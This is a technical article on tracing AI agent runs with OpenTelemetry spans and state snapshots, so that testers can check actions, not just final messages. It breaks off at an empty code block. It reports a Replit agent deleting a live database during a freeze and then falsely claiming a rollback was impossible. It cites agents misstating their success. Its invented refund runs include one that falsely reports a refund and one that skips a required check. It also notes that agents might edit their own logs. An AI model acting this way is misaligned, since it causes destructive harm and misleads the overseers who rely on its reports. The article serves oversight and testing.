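# Execution tracing for testing AI agents

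## Why a correct answer does not show that an agent worked

Execution tracing means recording each operation a program performs so that people can examine the run afterwards. Engineers developed it for large web services and now also use it to test AI agents. An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets the model use tools repeatedly to pursue a goal. Agents look up records, change databases, send messages and run code.

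A tester can evaluate a chatbot by grading its text. An agent also takes actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file, and usually ends with a message about them, which can differ from what it actually did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, argues that even a correct final answer does not show whether the agent had good grounds for its actions or at which step a failure began.

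### The agent loop

Most agents share one basic design. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that works on the user's own computer. The program around the model is the *harness*, and one request from a user sets off these steps:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one accepts, and the user's request.
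2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a message for the user or a *tool call*: a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the function. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message and no further tool call. Control then returns to the user.

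In Bolin's example, the model emits a call to a function named "shell" with a command to print a README file. The harness runs the command and appends the file's text under the same identifier as the call, and the model's next output can draw on that text. A single request may lead to hundreds of such calls. A *decision* is what the model emits at one step, whether a tool call, a message or a stop. The term refers only to the output and implies nothing about any reason inside the model for producing it.

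The model's only information about the run is what appears in its prompt. If a function takes effect but the harness receives only a timeout error, the next prompt contains the error and no sign of the effect. The harness also shapes the outcome as much as the model does, which is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the model and the harness working together.

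The *state* is the data outside the model that actions can change, such as database rows, files and payments. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes to the user's disk, but every turn still ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The loop ends with that message, and none of the five steps compares it with what is on the disk.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, ran into a false account of this kind in July 2025 while trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that should have blocked all changes. Lemkin's posts, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, add that the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback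 worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, while the account of the rollback comes from Lemkin himself. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is model output and poor evidence of why the deletion happened. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions.

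### Where tracing comes from

The remedy is a record that does not depend on the agent's own account, and software engineers already had a design for one. At Google in the 2000s, a single web search could involve thousands of machines. One server passed the query to hundreds of others, each searching its own piece of the index, while separate systems checked the spelling or looked for advertisements and images. When a search was slow, an engineer who knew only the total time could not tell which service had caused the delay, and might not even know which services the search had used, since other teams added and changed them from week to week.

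*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system that Google built in response. Dapper records each timed operation as a *span*, which has a name, a start time, an end time and its own identifier. A span normally also carries the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. All the spans from one request share another identifier, and an engineer can rebuild the request by joining each span to its parent, which produces a tree called a *trace*. The root span has no parent and usually represents the whole request.

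The same model later spread through the industry as open-source software. OpenTelemetry, which provides common tools for collecting traces, metrics and logs, began in 2019 as a merger of two projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body that backed the merger, made OpenTelemetry a graduated project in May 2026, according to its announcement, *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). OpenTelemetry's documentation defines a span as "a unit of work or operation", which is nearly the same as Dapper's "basic units of work".

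Agents fit this model well because an agent run is also a request that sets off many operations. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues record each user input and the agent's response as one trace, with a separate span for every model call, tool call and memory access. For testing, a trace is the linked record of one run's model calls, tool calls, their results and, if the engineers capture them, changes of state.

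Two of Dapper's design choices do not carry over as easily to testing agents. Google's engineers found that recording one request in thousands was enough for many purposes, and for privacy they stored the names of remote calls but not their contents. Both choices work well for finding slow services. But a tester who wants to know whether an agent refunded $30 or $80 needs the contents of the call, and sampling one run in a thousand will usually miss an error that occurs in one run out of fifty.

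### Answer, final state and path

With a trace and access to the state, a tester can inspect three things. The *answer* is what the agent tells the user. The *final state* is the condition of the outside data when the run ends. The *path* is the sequence of actions that led to that state. Anthropic illustrates the difference between answer and final state with a flight-booking agent. The agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

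Tests of the final state became a standard method through a benchmark for customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, a written policy, and a second language model to play the customer. When a conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the database that a correct run would have left behind. The score is a product of two factors:

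$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}$$

The factor $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the two databases are identical, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The run fails if either factor is 0. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money two choices would save. The agent may look up anything, but it passes only if its sole change to the database is the return of that bottle, with the refund going to the right card, and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

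That freedom is the method's main attraction. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) write in *A Matter of TASTE* that many different paths may be correct so long as they lead to the target state, so the tester need not foresee them all. But a forbidden path can lead there too. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. Their shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that returns the right item without asking leaves the same database as one that asks. Keren and colleagues add that τ-bench supports checks on individual actions, but that most tasks leave them out of the main score.

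A *path check* tests which actions the agent took, in what order and with what arguments. It also helps developers find out why a run failed. Kohl and colleagues observe that a test which treats the agent as a closed box gives little help with this. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe the same problem with whole benchmarks, where developers see a combined score move by a few points and do not know why.

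### Four runs of a refund agent

An invented example shows how the three kinds of check come apart. An online shop has an agent for refunds, with five tools:

- `verify_customer` compares the details in a request with the customer's account.
- `get_order` returns the contents and prices of an order.
- `check_refund_rules` returns whether the shop's rules allow a refund, and of how much.
- `issue_refund` pays money back and adds a row to the table of refunds.
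- `send_message` delivers a text to the customer.

Order 1001 cost $80 and included a $30 mug that arrived broken. The customer asks for the money back. The shop requires the agent to verify the customer before it reads the order, check the rules before it refunds anything, and refund $30 once.

Run A does all of this. The model makes five tool calls, one at a time, and then stops. Its trace has twelve spans: one for the whole run, six for the model calls and five for the tool calls. Run B refunds $30 without calling `check_refund_rules`. Run C never calls `issue_refund`. In run D the first refund succeeds but the payment service's reply times out, so the agent refunds again and the shop pays $60. All four runs send the customer the same message: "Your $30 refund is on its way."

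Suppose the shop's testers write three checks. The answer check looks for a promise of a $30 refund in the message. The final-state check requires the refunds table to contain exactly one new row, for $30 against order 1001. The path check requires `verify_customer` before `get_order`, `check_refund_rules` before `issue_refund`, and exactly one call to `issue_refund`, for $30.

| Run | Tool calls between `get_order` and `send_message` | Paid | Answer check | Final-state check | Path check |
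|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `check_refund_rules`, `issue_refund` | $30 | pass | pass | pass |
| B | `issue_refund` | $30 | pass | pass | **fail** |
| C | `check_refund_rules` | $0 | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| D | `check_refund_rules`, `issue_refund` (times out), `issue_refund` | $60 | pass | **fail** | **fail** |

The answer check passes every run because the message is the same in every run. In run C the message is false, as the refunds table shows. Run D is harder to judge because its message about a single $30 refund agrees with everything the model had received. After the timeout, the prompt contained one failed refund, and after the second attempt it contained one failure and one success. Retrying after a timeout is also reasonable when the tool only reads data; a second `get_order` would have done no harm.

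Run D also shows how much depends on the wording of a check. A final-state check for whether order 1001 had a completed refund would pass the run, since the order has two. A path check that counted only successful refund calls would also pass it, because the harness received only one success. A path check cannot replace a final-state check, because the calls in a trace are evidence of what the harness sent and received, and the payment records are needed to establish whether money moved.

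Only run B requires checking the path, because `check_refund_rules` reads data and changes nothing, so skipping it leaves no mark on the state. The shop could have prevented this run by making `issue_refund` reject any payment the rules did not allow. In τ-bench, the tools enforce some rules and the agent has to apply others itself. The tools return an error if the agent names a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but in the airline tasks the agent has to work out how many bags a passenger must pay for.

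Run B refunded the right sum, but it should still fail the test because it skipped the rules check, which the shop requires before any refund is paid. The $30 happened to be what the rules allowed. On an order past its refund deadline, the same shortcut would pay out money the shop does not owe. Anthropic warns against tests that demand a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. In its experience, it is often better to grade what the agent produced. That advice is sound when a step is only a means to an end. If the rules check were just one way of finding the $30 figure, an agent that found it another way would deserve to pass. But some required steps prevent harm that the final result does not show. An agent that reads an order before verifying the customer may disclose someone's purchases to a stranger,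 and the database will look exactly as it should afterwards.

So the path check for this shop contains only the shop's own requirements. A run that reads the order twice or calls `check_refund_rules` a second time still passes. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent combines the methods in a similar way. It checks the final state for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and separately requires calls that verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation.

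## What to record during a run, and how

The shop's path check needs the name, order and arguments of every tool call, and its final-state check needs the refunds table. To get them, engineers add *instrumentation*: code that observes a program as it runs and records what happens. For an agent, the work goes roughly in this order:

1. List the facts that the planned checks depend on. For the refund agent these include the amount passed to `issue_refund` and the rows of the refunds table.
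2. Find the places in the harness where those facts appear. The usual ones are the start and end of the run, the request to the model, and the function that carries out tool calls.
3. Add code at those places that opens a span, fills in its contents and closes it.
4. Copy the relevant state before the run starts and after each tool call that could change it.
5. Send the spans and the copies to storage that the agent cannot write to.
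6. Run one case whose correct trace the tester already knows, and compare. Run A should produce twelve spans, so a trace with eleven means that the instrumentation has a gap.

### What each span must hold

The span for a model call should hold the model's full input and output. The input consists of the standing instructions, the conversation so far, the list of available tools and the settings.

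The list of tools is easy to leave out of the record, but run C shows why it matters. The agent never calls `issue_refund`, and the tester needs the recorded list to check whether the model made a mistake or someone had accidentally dropped the tool from the list. In run D, the tester needs the recorded prompt, because the second refund looks like a random repetition without the timeout error that the prompt contains.

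The span also needs two model names, the one requested and the specific version that responded, because customers can often request a model under a general name. OpenTelemetry has a separate field for each, with `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as its sample values. If the provider points the general name at a newer version overnight, only the second field changes. The settings to record include the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the maximum output length. The span also needs the reason the model stopped, because a tool call cut short by the length limit can otherwise look like a badly formed one.

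For a tool call, the span should hold the tool's name, its arguments, the result, any error and the call's identifier. A full trace contains the arguments twice, once in the model's output and once in the tool's span. If the payment service counts in cents, the harness converts the amounts, and a customer receives $3,000 instead of $30, comparing the two copies shows whether the model or the harness introduced the error. The type of error matters because a rejected refund moves no money, but a refund that times out may have gone through. If the agent calls `issue_refund` twice, the identifier is needed to match each call to its result, because both calls have the same tool name.

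The span for the whole run should include the versions of the prompt and the harness code. Otherwise, when the pass rate drops from one week to the next, nobody can tell whether a change to the prompt or the code caused the drop.

### Why the state needs its own record

Spans cover what the harness sent and received, and the state can change in ways that neither reveals. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents*, therefore define the record of a run as a pair of sequences. The first contains the tool events:

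$$\mathcal{T} = (e_1, \dots, e_N)$$

Each event is either a call $(\tau, \alpha)$, with the tool's name $\tau$ and arguments $\alpha$, or a return $(\tau, \beta)$, with the result $\beta$. The second sequence contains the states:

$$\Sigma = (\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m)$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the state before the run and $\sigma_j$ is the state after the $j$-th completed tool call. The full record is $(\mathcal{T}, \Sigma)$.

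Run A has ten events (five calls and five returns) and six states. The refunds table stays the same from $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_3$ and has a new $30 row from $\sigma_4$ onwards. In run D, the fourth call returns a timeout, yet $\sigma_4$ already contains a $30 row, and $\sigma_5$ contains a second one. A tester with only $\mathcal{T}$ would miss the first payment, and one with only $\Sigma$ would not know why there was a second.

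The snapshot before the run is necessary because the final-state check looks for a *new* row. If order 1001 already had a $30 refund from last month, a tester with only the final table could wrongly conclude that run C, which paid nothing, had paid that refund.

Snapshots during the run catch changes that disappear before the end. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent editing a document runs a script called `audit.py`, which secretly creates a directory without permission. A later cleanup step deletes the directory. The logs show only that the script ran, and the final state is clean. An evaluator with just those two records would call the run secure.

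Fu and colleagues record only the facts that their checks use, because copying a whole file system after every step would be impractical. Their checks can read a file, search file names, search file contents or run a shell command that inspects the system, all without changing anything. However, this method misses changes that nobody thought to look for. If the refund agent also overwrote the customer's address, a recorder limited to the refunds table would miss it. A test database is often small enough to copy in full, and τ-bench compares entire databases at the end of a run. A sensible compromise is to make full copies at the start and end of a run and record only selected facts after each tool call.

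A snapshot can also be wrong if the harness takes it too early. A payment may go through after the harness times out, so a snapshot taken at the timeout would miss it. The harness should take the final snapshot only once the payment service has nothing left in progress.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

If two teams recorded all of this under different names, a check written for one team's agent would fail to run on the other's traces. OpenTelemetry addresses this with *semantic conventions*, which it describes as a shared way for people who write instrumentation to describe what they observe (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Its working group for generative AI started in April 2024, according to Greptime (2026), a software vendor. The group began with calls to language models and later added agents and tools.

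Three types of span cover most of an agent run. An `invoke_agent` span represents the run as a whole, a `chat` span represents one model call, and an `execute_tool` span represents one tool call. Run A would look like this, with invented values and shortened identifiers:

```
trace 4f9a
01 invoke_agent refund-agent           0.0–8.2 s  agent 1.4.0, prompt 12
├─ 02 chat example-model               0.0–1.1    emits call_1
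├─ 03 execute_tool verify_customer     1.1–1.3    call_1: match
├─ 04 chat example-model               1.3–2.4    emits call_2
├─ 05 execute_tool get_order           2.4–2.5    call_2: 1001, total $80, mug $30
├─ 06 chat example-model               2.5–3.7    emits call_3
├─ 07 execute_tool check_refund_rules  3.7–3.8    call_3: allowed, $30
├─ 08 chat example-model               3.8–4.9    emits call_4
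├─ 09 execute_tool issue_refund        4.9–5.8    call_4: $30, completed
├─ 10 chat example-model               5.8–7.0    emits call_5
├─ 11 execute_tool send_message        7.0–7.2    call_5: delivered
└─ 12 chat example-model               7.2–8.2    stops
```

Span 01 is the root and the parent of the other eleven. The example in the documentation for agent-sdk, a library for building agents, has the same basic layout, with `chat` and `execute_tool` spans directly under `invoke_agent`. Work inside the payment service would appear in this tree only if the harness sent the trace ID with its request.

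The details are in named fields called *attributes*. The main ones come from two OpenTelemetry documents, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The sample values below are from spans 01, 08 and 09 of run A.

| What to record | Attribute | Requirement | Value in run A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the agent | `gen_ai.agent.version` | when available | 1.4.0 |
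| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | when available | example-model |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | recommended | example-model-2026-09-01 |
| Temperature | `gen_ai.request.temperature` | recommended | 0.0 |
| Standing instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | opt-in | the shop's refund policy |
| Conversation so far | `gen_ai.input.messages` | opt-in | the request, three calls, three results |
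| Available tools | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | opt-in | all five tools |
| Model's output | `gen_ai.output.messages` | opt-in | a call to `issue_refund` |
| Tool's name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | recommended | `issue_refund` |
| Call identifier | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | recommended | call_4 |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | opt-in | order 1001, $30 |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | opt-in | completed |
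| Error | `error.type` | if the call failed | none (in run D, `timeout`) |

The version of the prompt can go in an attribute of the team's own.

The fields marked "opt-in" hold the contents, and they are off unless someone turns them on. With the default settings, the shop could still see that run B skipped `check_refund_rules` and that run D called `issue_refund` twice, but it couldn't tell a refund of $80 from a refund of $30.

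Tools differ in how users turn on content capture. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses three environment variables, which the evaluation software company Braintrust lists as `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS`, `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` and `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`. In the coding-agent integrations from Grafana, a monitoring software company, users choose during setup whether to capture content. By default, these integrations send only the model name, token usage, tool names and timing.

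OpenTelemetry gives developers three options: leave the contents out, put them on the spans, or store them elsewhere and put a reference on the span. It considers putting them on the spans suitable for systems not yet in production, where most testing happens, and recommends storing them elsewhere for production systems with sensitive or bulky data.

### Are the conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry labels these conventions, and every attribute that begins with `gen_ai`, "Development" rather than stable. The only stable attributes in its lists are general ones, such as `error.type` and `server.address`. Its pages don't support two accounts published in 2026. Business Tech Navigator reported that the working group had released a stable specification, and OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, describes stability as varying from one section to another.

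Those pages do not quite settle the matter, because OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* describes the old page as no longer maintained and directs readers to a separate repository. Wang (2026) examined the new repository in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* and found that the conventions moved there in June 2026, that they still had the "Development" label, and that the repository had no official release as of August 21. The claim of a stable release therefore looks wrong.

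Unstable field names can make a tester's checks unreliable. OpenTelemetry asks instrumentation built for version 1.36.0 or earlier of its conventions to keep the old names unless the user sets `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. Two agents in the same company can therefore record the same data under different names, and an update can rename a field that a check relies on. A check that no refund exceeds $30 would then find no refunds and pass. Recording the version of the conventions with each trace makes this easier to spot, and so does a check that fails when an expected field is missing.

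Providers have adopted the conventions anyway. On October 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that developers could export traces from its Claude Platform to any tool that accepts OpenTelemetry data. According to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), the export is in public beta, follows the generative AI conventions and covers each agent turn, model call and tool use, "with latency, tokens, and IDs". Developers using the Messages API or Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents, add a destination in the Claude Console. Anthropic's software libraries export traces automatically. In November, Anthropic added Databricks MLflow to the supported destinations (Daws, *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*, 2026).

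This saves a good deal of work on model calls, but the shop still needs its own recording. If the shop runs its own harness, Anthropic's servers receive the request to the model and later the result the harness reports. The refund happens in the shop's systems, and Anthropic cannot see the refunds table.

### Three ways to instrument an agent

Many agents run on a *framework*, a ready-made harness that developers fill with their own prompts and tools. Frameworks often let outside code register a *hook*, a function that the framework calls when a certain event occurs. Grafana offers hooks for LangChain, OpenAI Agents, Google ADK and several other frameworks, which capture model calls without developers having to add code to each one. This is the quickest method, and its coverage depends on whoever wrote the hooks. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI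 Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes writing hooks as finding suitable places in the framework, translating its operations into the conventions, testing the result and repairing it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, while a program called Weaver checks the spans they produce and engineers review the code.

The second method is to write the spans by hand. OpenTelemetry encourages it for tools that automatic instrumentation does not cover, since an application's own code often runs them directly. It can take less effort than it sounds. If all tool calls pass through one function in the harness, then wrapping that function covers all five of the shop's tools:

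```python
def run_tool(call):
    with tracer.start_as_current_span(f"execute_tool {call.name}") as span:
        span.set_attribute("gen_ai.operation.name", "execute_tool")
        span.set_attribute("gen_ai.tool.name", call.name)
        span.set_attribute("gen_ai.tool.call.id", call.id)
        span.set_attribute("gen_ai.tool.call.arguments", json.dumps(call.arguments))
        try:
            result = tools[call.name](**call.arguments)
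            span.set_attribute("gen_ai.tool.call.result", json.dumps(result))
            return result
        except Exception as error:
            span.set_attribute("error.type", type(error).__name__)
            raise
        finally:
            span.set_attribute("shop.refunds", json.dumps(read_refunds()))
```

The function opens a span, records the request, runs the tool and records either the result or the error. The last line copies the refunds table whether or not the tool succeeded. In run D, that copy would store the first $30 payment in the same span as the timeout.

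A *proxy* is a separate program that records each request from the harness and passes it on to the service being called. agentgateway's *Grafana Cloud* describes one that sends its traces through a *collector*, a program that receives spans and forwards them to storage. A proxy needs little or no change to the agent's code and works with any programming language. When it stands in front of the model, it records the exact prompt that left the harness, which a hook inside the framework may not. But if `issue_refund` is a function inside the harness, the proxy can't record the function running. It records only the model's request for the refund and the result that the harness reports in its next request. Recording from the operating system's kernel also leaves the source code unchanged. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its software for this in October.

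For the refund agent, it is probably best to use the framework's hooks to record the model calls and hand-written spans with snapshots to record the five tools. A proxy makes more sense when the testers cannot change the agent's code.

### What goes wrong, and how it shows

A missing span is dangerous because it looks like a missing action. If the span for `check_refund_rules` disappeared from run A, the trace would look like run B and a correct run would fail. If one of the two `issue_refund` spans disappeared from run D, the path check would count only one and miss the extra call. Spans go missing when the framework has no hook for an operation, or when a developer calls a new function that the instrumentation does not cover. They can also be lost in a crash, since OpenTelemetry's libraries normally send a span only after it ends. The tester can detect many of these gaps by checking that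 every tool call in a model's output has an `execute_tool` span with the same identifier. If a call has no matching span, either the harness did not run the tool or the recorder missed it.

Contents can also go missing from a span that is otherwise complete. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts may exceed the size limits of the systems that store traces, and it allows instrumentation to shorten individual messages. Careful shortening leaves a valid record, so the missing text can be harder to notice than after an abrupt cut. Recording each message's original length would reveal the loss. Fiddler, another monitoring company, reports that when prompt capture is off in Claude Code, the prompt field contains a placeholder for redacted text, which an automatic evaluator will score as if it were the user's prompt. Some content may be missing even with every capture setting on, since Fiddler lists model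 responses and tool inputs and outputs as unavailable in Claude Code's trace spans.

*Sampling* means keeping only some of the traces, usually to save money. Suppose the refund agent fails in one run out of fifty and the shop keeps 1% of its traces. In 1,000 runs about 20 will fail, and the chance that the shop has kept even one of those is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

Choosing which traces to keep is difficult at the start of a run. OpenTelemetry lists attributes that should be available then to guide the choice, such as the operation, the provider and the requested model, but none of them indicates whether the run will fail. A system that waits until the end of the run can keep every trace with an error. Runs B and C contain no errors, though, so to keep those it would have to apply the checks before discarding any traces. In a test suite, the simplest policy is to keep every trace.

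Keeping everything has a cost, and for agents it grows faster than the number of steps. The harness sends the whole conversation again with every model call, so each `chat` span holds another copy of everything before it. If the first prompt has $p$ tokens (pieces of text, typically a few characters long) and each step adds $d$ more, the inputs of $n$ model calls take up

$$np + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

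tokens. With $p = 3{,}000$ and $d = 500$, the six model calls of run A come to 25,500 tokens. A coding agent that makes 200 calls would store about 10.5 million, although its last prompt contains only 102,500. Storing each message once and referring to it from later spans removes most of this repetition. OpenTelemetry supports references to outside storage but has not yet documented a common way to write them, so different tools may not be able to follow each other's. Monitoring services may charge for the volume directly. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Traces Turns the Proxy Layer into OpenTelemetry Spans* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large network of proxies, moved its tracing product to pricing by the amount of data received and retained from December 1.

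Prompts and tool results also contain personal data. The trace of run A includes a customer's account details and purchases, which people who debug the agent may have no right to see. In tests, the simplest protection is to use invented customers. When the traces come from real use, the shop can remove personal details before storing the traces. If it replaces each email address with its own code, rather than replacing them all with the same word, engineers can still check whether `verify_customer` received the right address. Storing the contents outside the spans also helps, because the shop can then give engineers access to the spans alone. Anthropic lets business customers of its Office add-ins send the audit records to their own collector, so that they control encryption and how long to keep the data.

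Removing details from messages makes the record differ from what the model received. OpenTelemetry allows a function to edit messages before the instrumentation records them, and the span then contains the edited version. A tester who wants to rerun the agent from a stored trace needs to know whether its messages were edited.

Someone could also change a trace after the run, and the agent itself might do so if it can write to the place where the traces are stored. A coding agent with full access to a computer could delete its own log file in the course of an ordinary cleanup. Sending each span to another machine as soon as it ends, under credentials that the agent does not have, prevents most of this. To make later changes detectable, the receiving machine can link the records with a hash function $H$, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. For each record $s_i$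 it computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, s_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining the two texts. Changing one record changes every later code. An intruder who controls the whole log can recompute them all, so somebody else must hold a copy of the latest code. Even then, the chain protects only what arrived, and a harness that never sent the second refund's span would leave a perfectly valid chain.

The law will also require some systems to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An amendment postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

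## Linking a model's decision to what it caused

A complete log records the events of a run in sequence, but the sequence alone does not show how one event depends on another. When an agent looks up an order and then issues a refund, the lookup may have supplied the refund amount, justified the refund, or had nothing to do with it, and the timestamps look the same in each case.

A trace can hold evidence of three separate links: which operation started which, where a value came from, and what justified an action. Identifiers establish which operation started which. A tester compares the contents of the spans to find where a value came from. Deciding whether an action was justified takes judgment and a written list of what the action required.

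### Influence and support

In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an outcome from what supports it. If the customer had written that another employee promised $50 back, that claim might lead the agent to refund $50, but it wouldn't prove that the shop owes the money. Evidence can also support an action without influencing it. In run A, `verify_customer` returned a match, which the shop requires, but the trace doesn't show that a mismatch would have stopped the model.

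The survey treats a run as a graph. Its nodes are artifacts, such as a tool's result, and occurrences, such as a tool call. Nine relations join them, in four families:

| Family | Relations | Example in run A | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | use, generate, update | `get_order` generates a result, and the next model call uses it | mostly from the harness's log |
| Derivation | derive | the $30 in the refund call comes from an earlier result | by comparing or tracking contents |
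| Cause | trigger, depend on | without "allowed, $30", the model would not have refunded $30 | usually by changing a step and rerunning |
| Support | support, contradict, invalidate | "allowed, $30" justifies a $30 refund | by judging contents against a standard |

Each relation also has an origin, which determines how far a tester can rely on it. Wang and colleagues call a relation "instrumented" if the harness logs it as it happens, "inferred" if a person or a model adds it afterwards, and "declared" if it rests on the agent's own account. Declared relations are the least reliable, because an agent can cite a document that does not support its claim.

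A log of every token contains no more relations of cause or support than a log of every step, so finer logging alone won't show a team why its agent acted. Wang and colleagues would prioritize the ability to rerun an agent and agreed rules for judging support over more detailed logs.

Existing benchmarks each test only some of these links. Of the 25 entries in the survey's catalogue, none evaluates the complete chain across evidence, tools, memory, safety and recovery. Only four have full labels showing which evidence supports which claim, and all four test written answers without tool calls. Wang and colleagues built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting works, so it may have missed some benchmarks. They also coded the entries without an independent second coder.

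### Following the $30 through run A

In the trace of run A, span 09 records the refund and span 08 records the model call that requested it. The call identifier `call_4` links the two because it appears in both the output of span 08 and span 09. The tree alone does not show this link, because the parent of span 09 is span 01, which represents the whole run.

The amount takes a longer route:

1. In span 05, `get_order` returns order 1001 with the mug at $30.
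2. The harness adds this result to the prompt. In span 06 the model emits a call to `check_refund_rules`.
3. In span 07, the rules check returns "allowed, $30".
4. The prompt in span 08 now contains both results, and the model emits `call_4`, a refund of $30.
5. In span 09, the harness runs `issue_refund` with $30.

Ordinary code copies each tool result into the prompt and each argument from the model's output into the tool, so a tester can check those copies exactly. Span 08 is harder to check because its prompt contains $30 twice, once as a price and once as a permitted refund. The trace does not show which one the model copied, or whether it drew on both.

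Security engineers follow values through ordinary programs with *taint tracking*, which marks a value at its source and passes the mark to everything the program computes from it. This works badly for a language model because any part of the prompt can affect any later token, so a strict tracker would mark the entire prompt as the source of the $30.

Comparing values is the practical alternative, but it can produce a false link when two sources happen to contain the same number, or miss a real one when the number changes form, such as when the model adds two prices. Choosing distinctive test values removes much of the ambiguity. If a mug costs $31.47 and the rules allow a refund of $28.32 after a handling fee, a refund of $31.47 almost certainly came from the price, and the agent did not apply the result of the rules check.

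### Evidence before action

In run B, every operation has its identifiers and the $30 has a plain source in `get_order`. What the run lacks is any evidence that the shop's rules allowed a refund. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give a definition that catches this. For each action $a$ that changes outside data, the tester lists the requirements $\mathcal{R}(a)$, the facts that the agent must establish beforehand. If the agent establishes fact $r$ at time $t_r$ and acts at time $t_a$, the evidence supports the action when

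$$t_r < t_a \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}(a)$$

For the shop's `issue_refund`, the list could contain three facts: the customer's details match the account, order 1001 includes the $30 mug, and the rules allow a $30 refund. The agent establishes all three before it pays in run A, but only the first two in run B.

Evidence about one item does not support a claim about another. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent that reads an amount of $49.99 from charge C1 has not established the amount of charge C2, even if C2 is also for $49.99. Likewise, a $30 mug in order 1002 would not support a refund on order 1001, though a check that compared only the numbers would accept it. Their evaluator therefore records each fact in a ledger with the call it came from and the item it concerns.

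One action can depend on the result of an earlier one. If a refund returns the identifier R42, a later notification about that refund has to use R42. When a tool's reply does not show whether the state has changed, the agent has to check the state before relying on the change. Run D fails because the agent issued a second refund after a timeout, which does not show that the first attempt failed. None of the agent's five tools returns past payments, so it could not have checked. Fixing this requires a tool that looks up past payments as much as it requires a better model.

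Lin and colleagues built a benchmark of 656 cases around this definition, in fields from customer service to healthcare, and ran each of ten combinations of model and harness on it three times. In 86 cases, the model only has to allow, block or defer a proposed action. The combinations got 77.9% to 97.7% of these right. In the 131 cases where the agent had to gather the evidence and then take one action, they succeeded in 31.3% to 61.1%. Agents often failed because they ended the investigation early without acting, or acted before the evidence was complete. Once they had the evidence, they usually carried out a single action correctly.

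The two groups contain different cases, so the gap between them is only a rough measure. The scores also depend on the lists of requirements, because an agent fails if it skips a required lookup, even when it reaches the right result. Even so, a model's good judgment on prepared cases is weak evidence that it will prepare its own cases properly.

The definition concerns what the agent had in front of it. As Lin and colleagues point out, the record does not show what the model relied on internally. In run A, the model may have ignored the words "allowed, $30". A shop can strengthen the link by changing its tools. If `check_refund_rules` returned an approval code for one order and one amount, and `issue_refund` required that code to pay, the code in the arguments would link each payment to a particular rules check.

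### Carrying the trace to other services

In run D, the agent's trace contains one failed refund call and one successful one, but the payment service's record contains two completed refunds. To match the two records, a tester needs to know which tool call each refund came from.

Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a common way to pass this information along:

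1. The harness sends the identifiers of the trace and of its `issue_refund` span with the request to the payment service, in a header named `traceparent`.
2. The payment service reads the header and opens its own span, with the same trace identifier and the harness's span as the parent.
3. Both programs send their spans to the same storage, where the payment appears under the tool call that requested it.

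The header is a single line of text:

```
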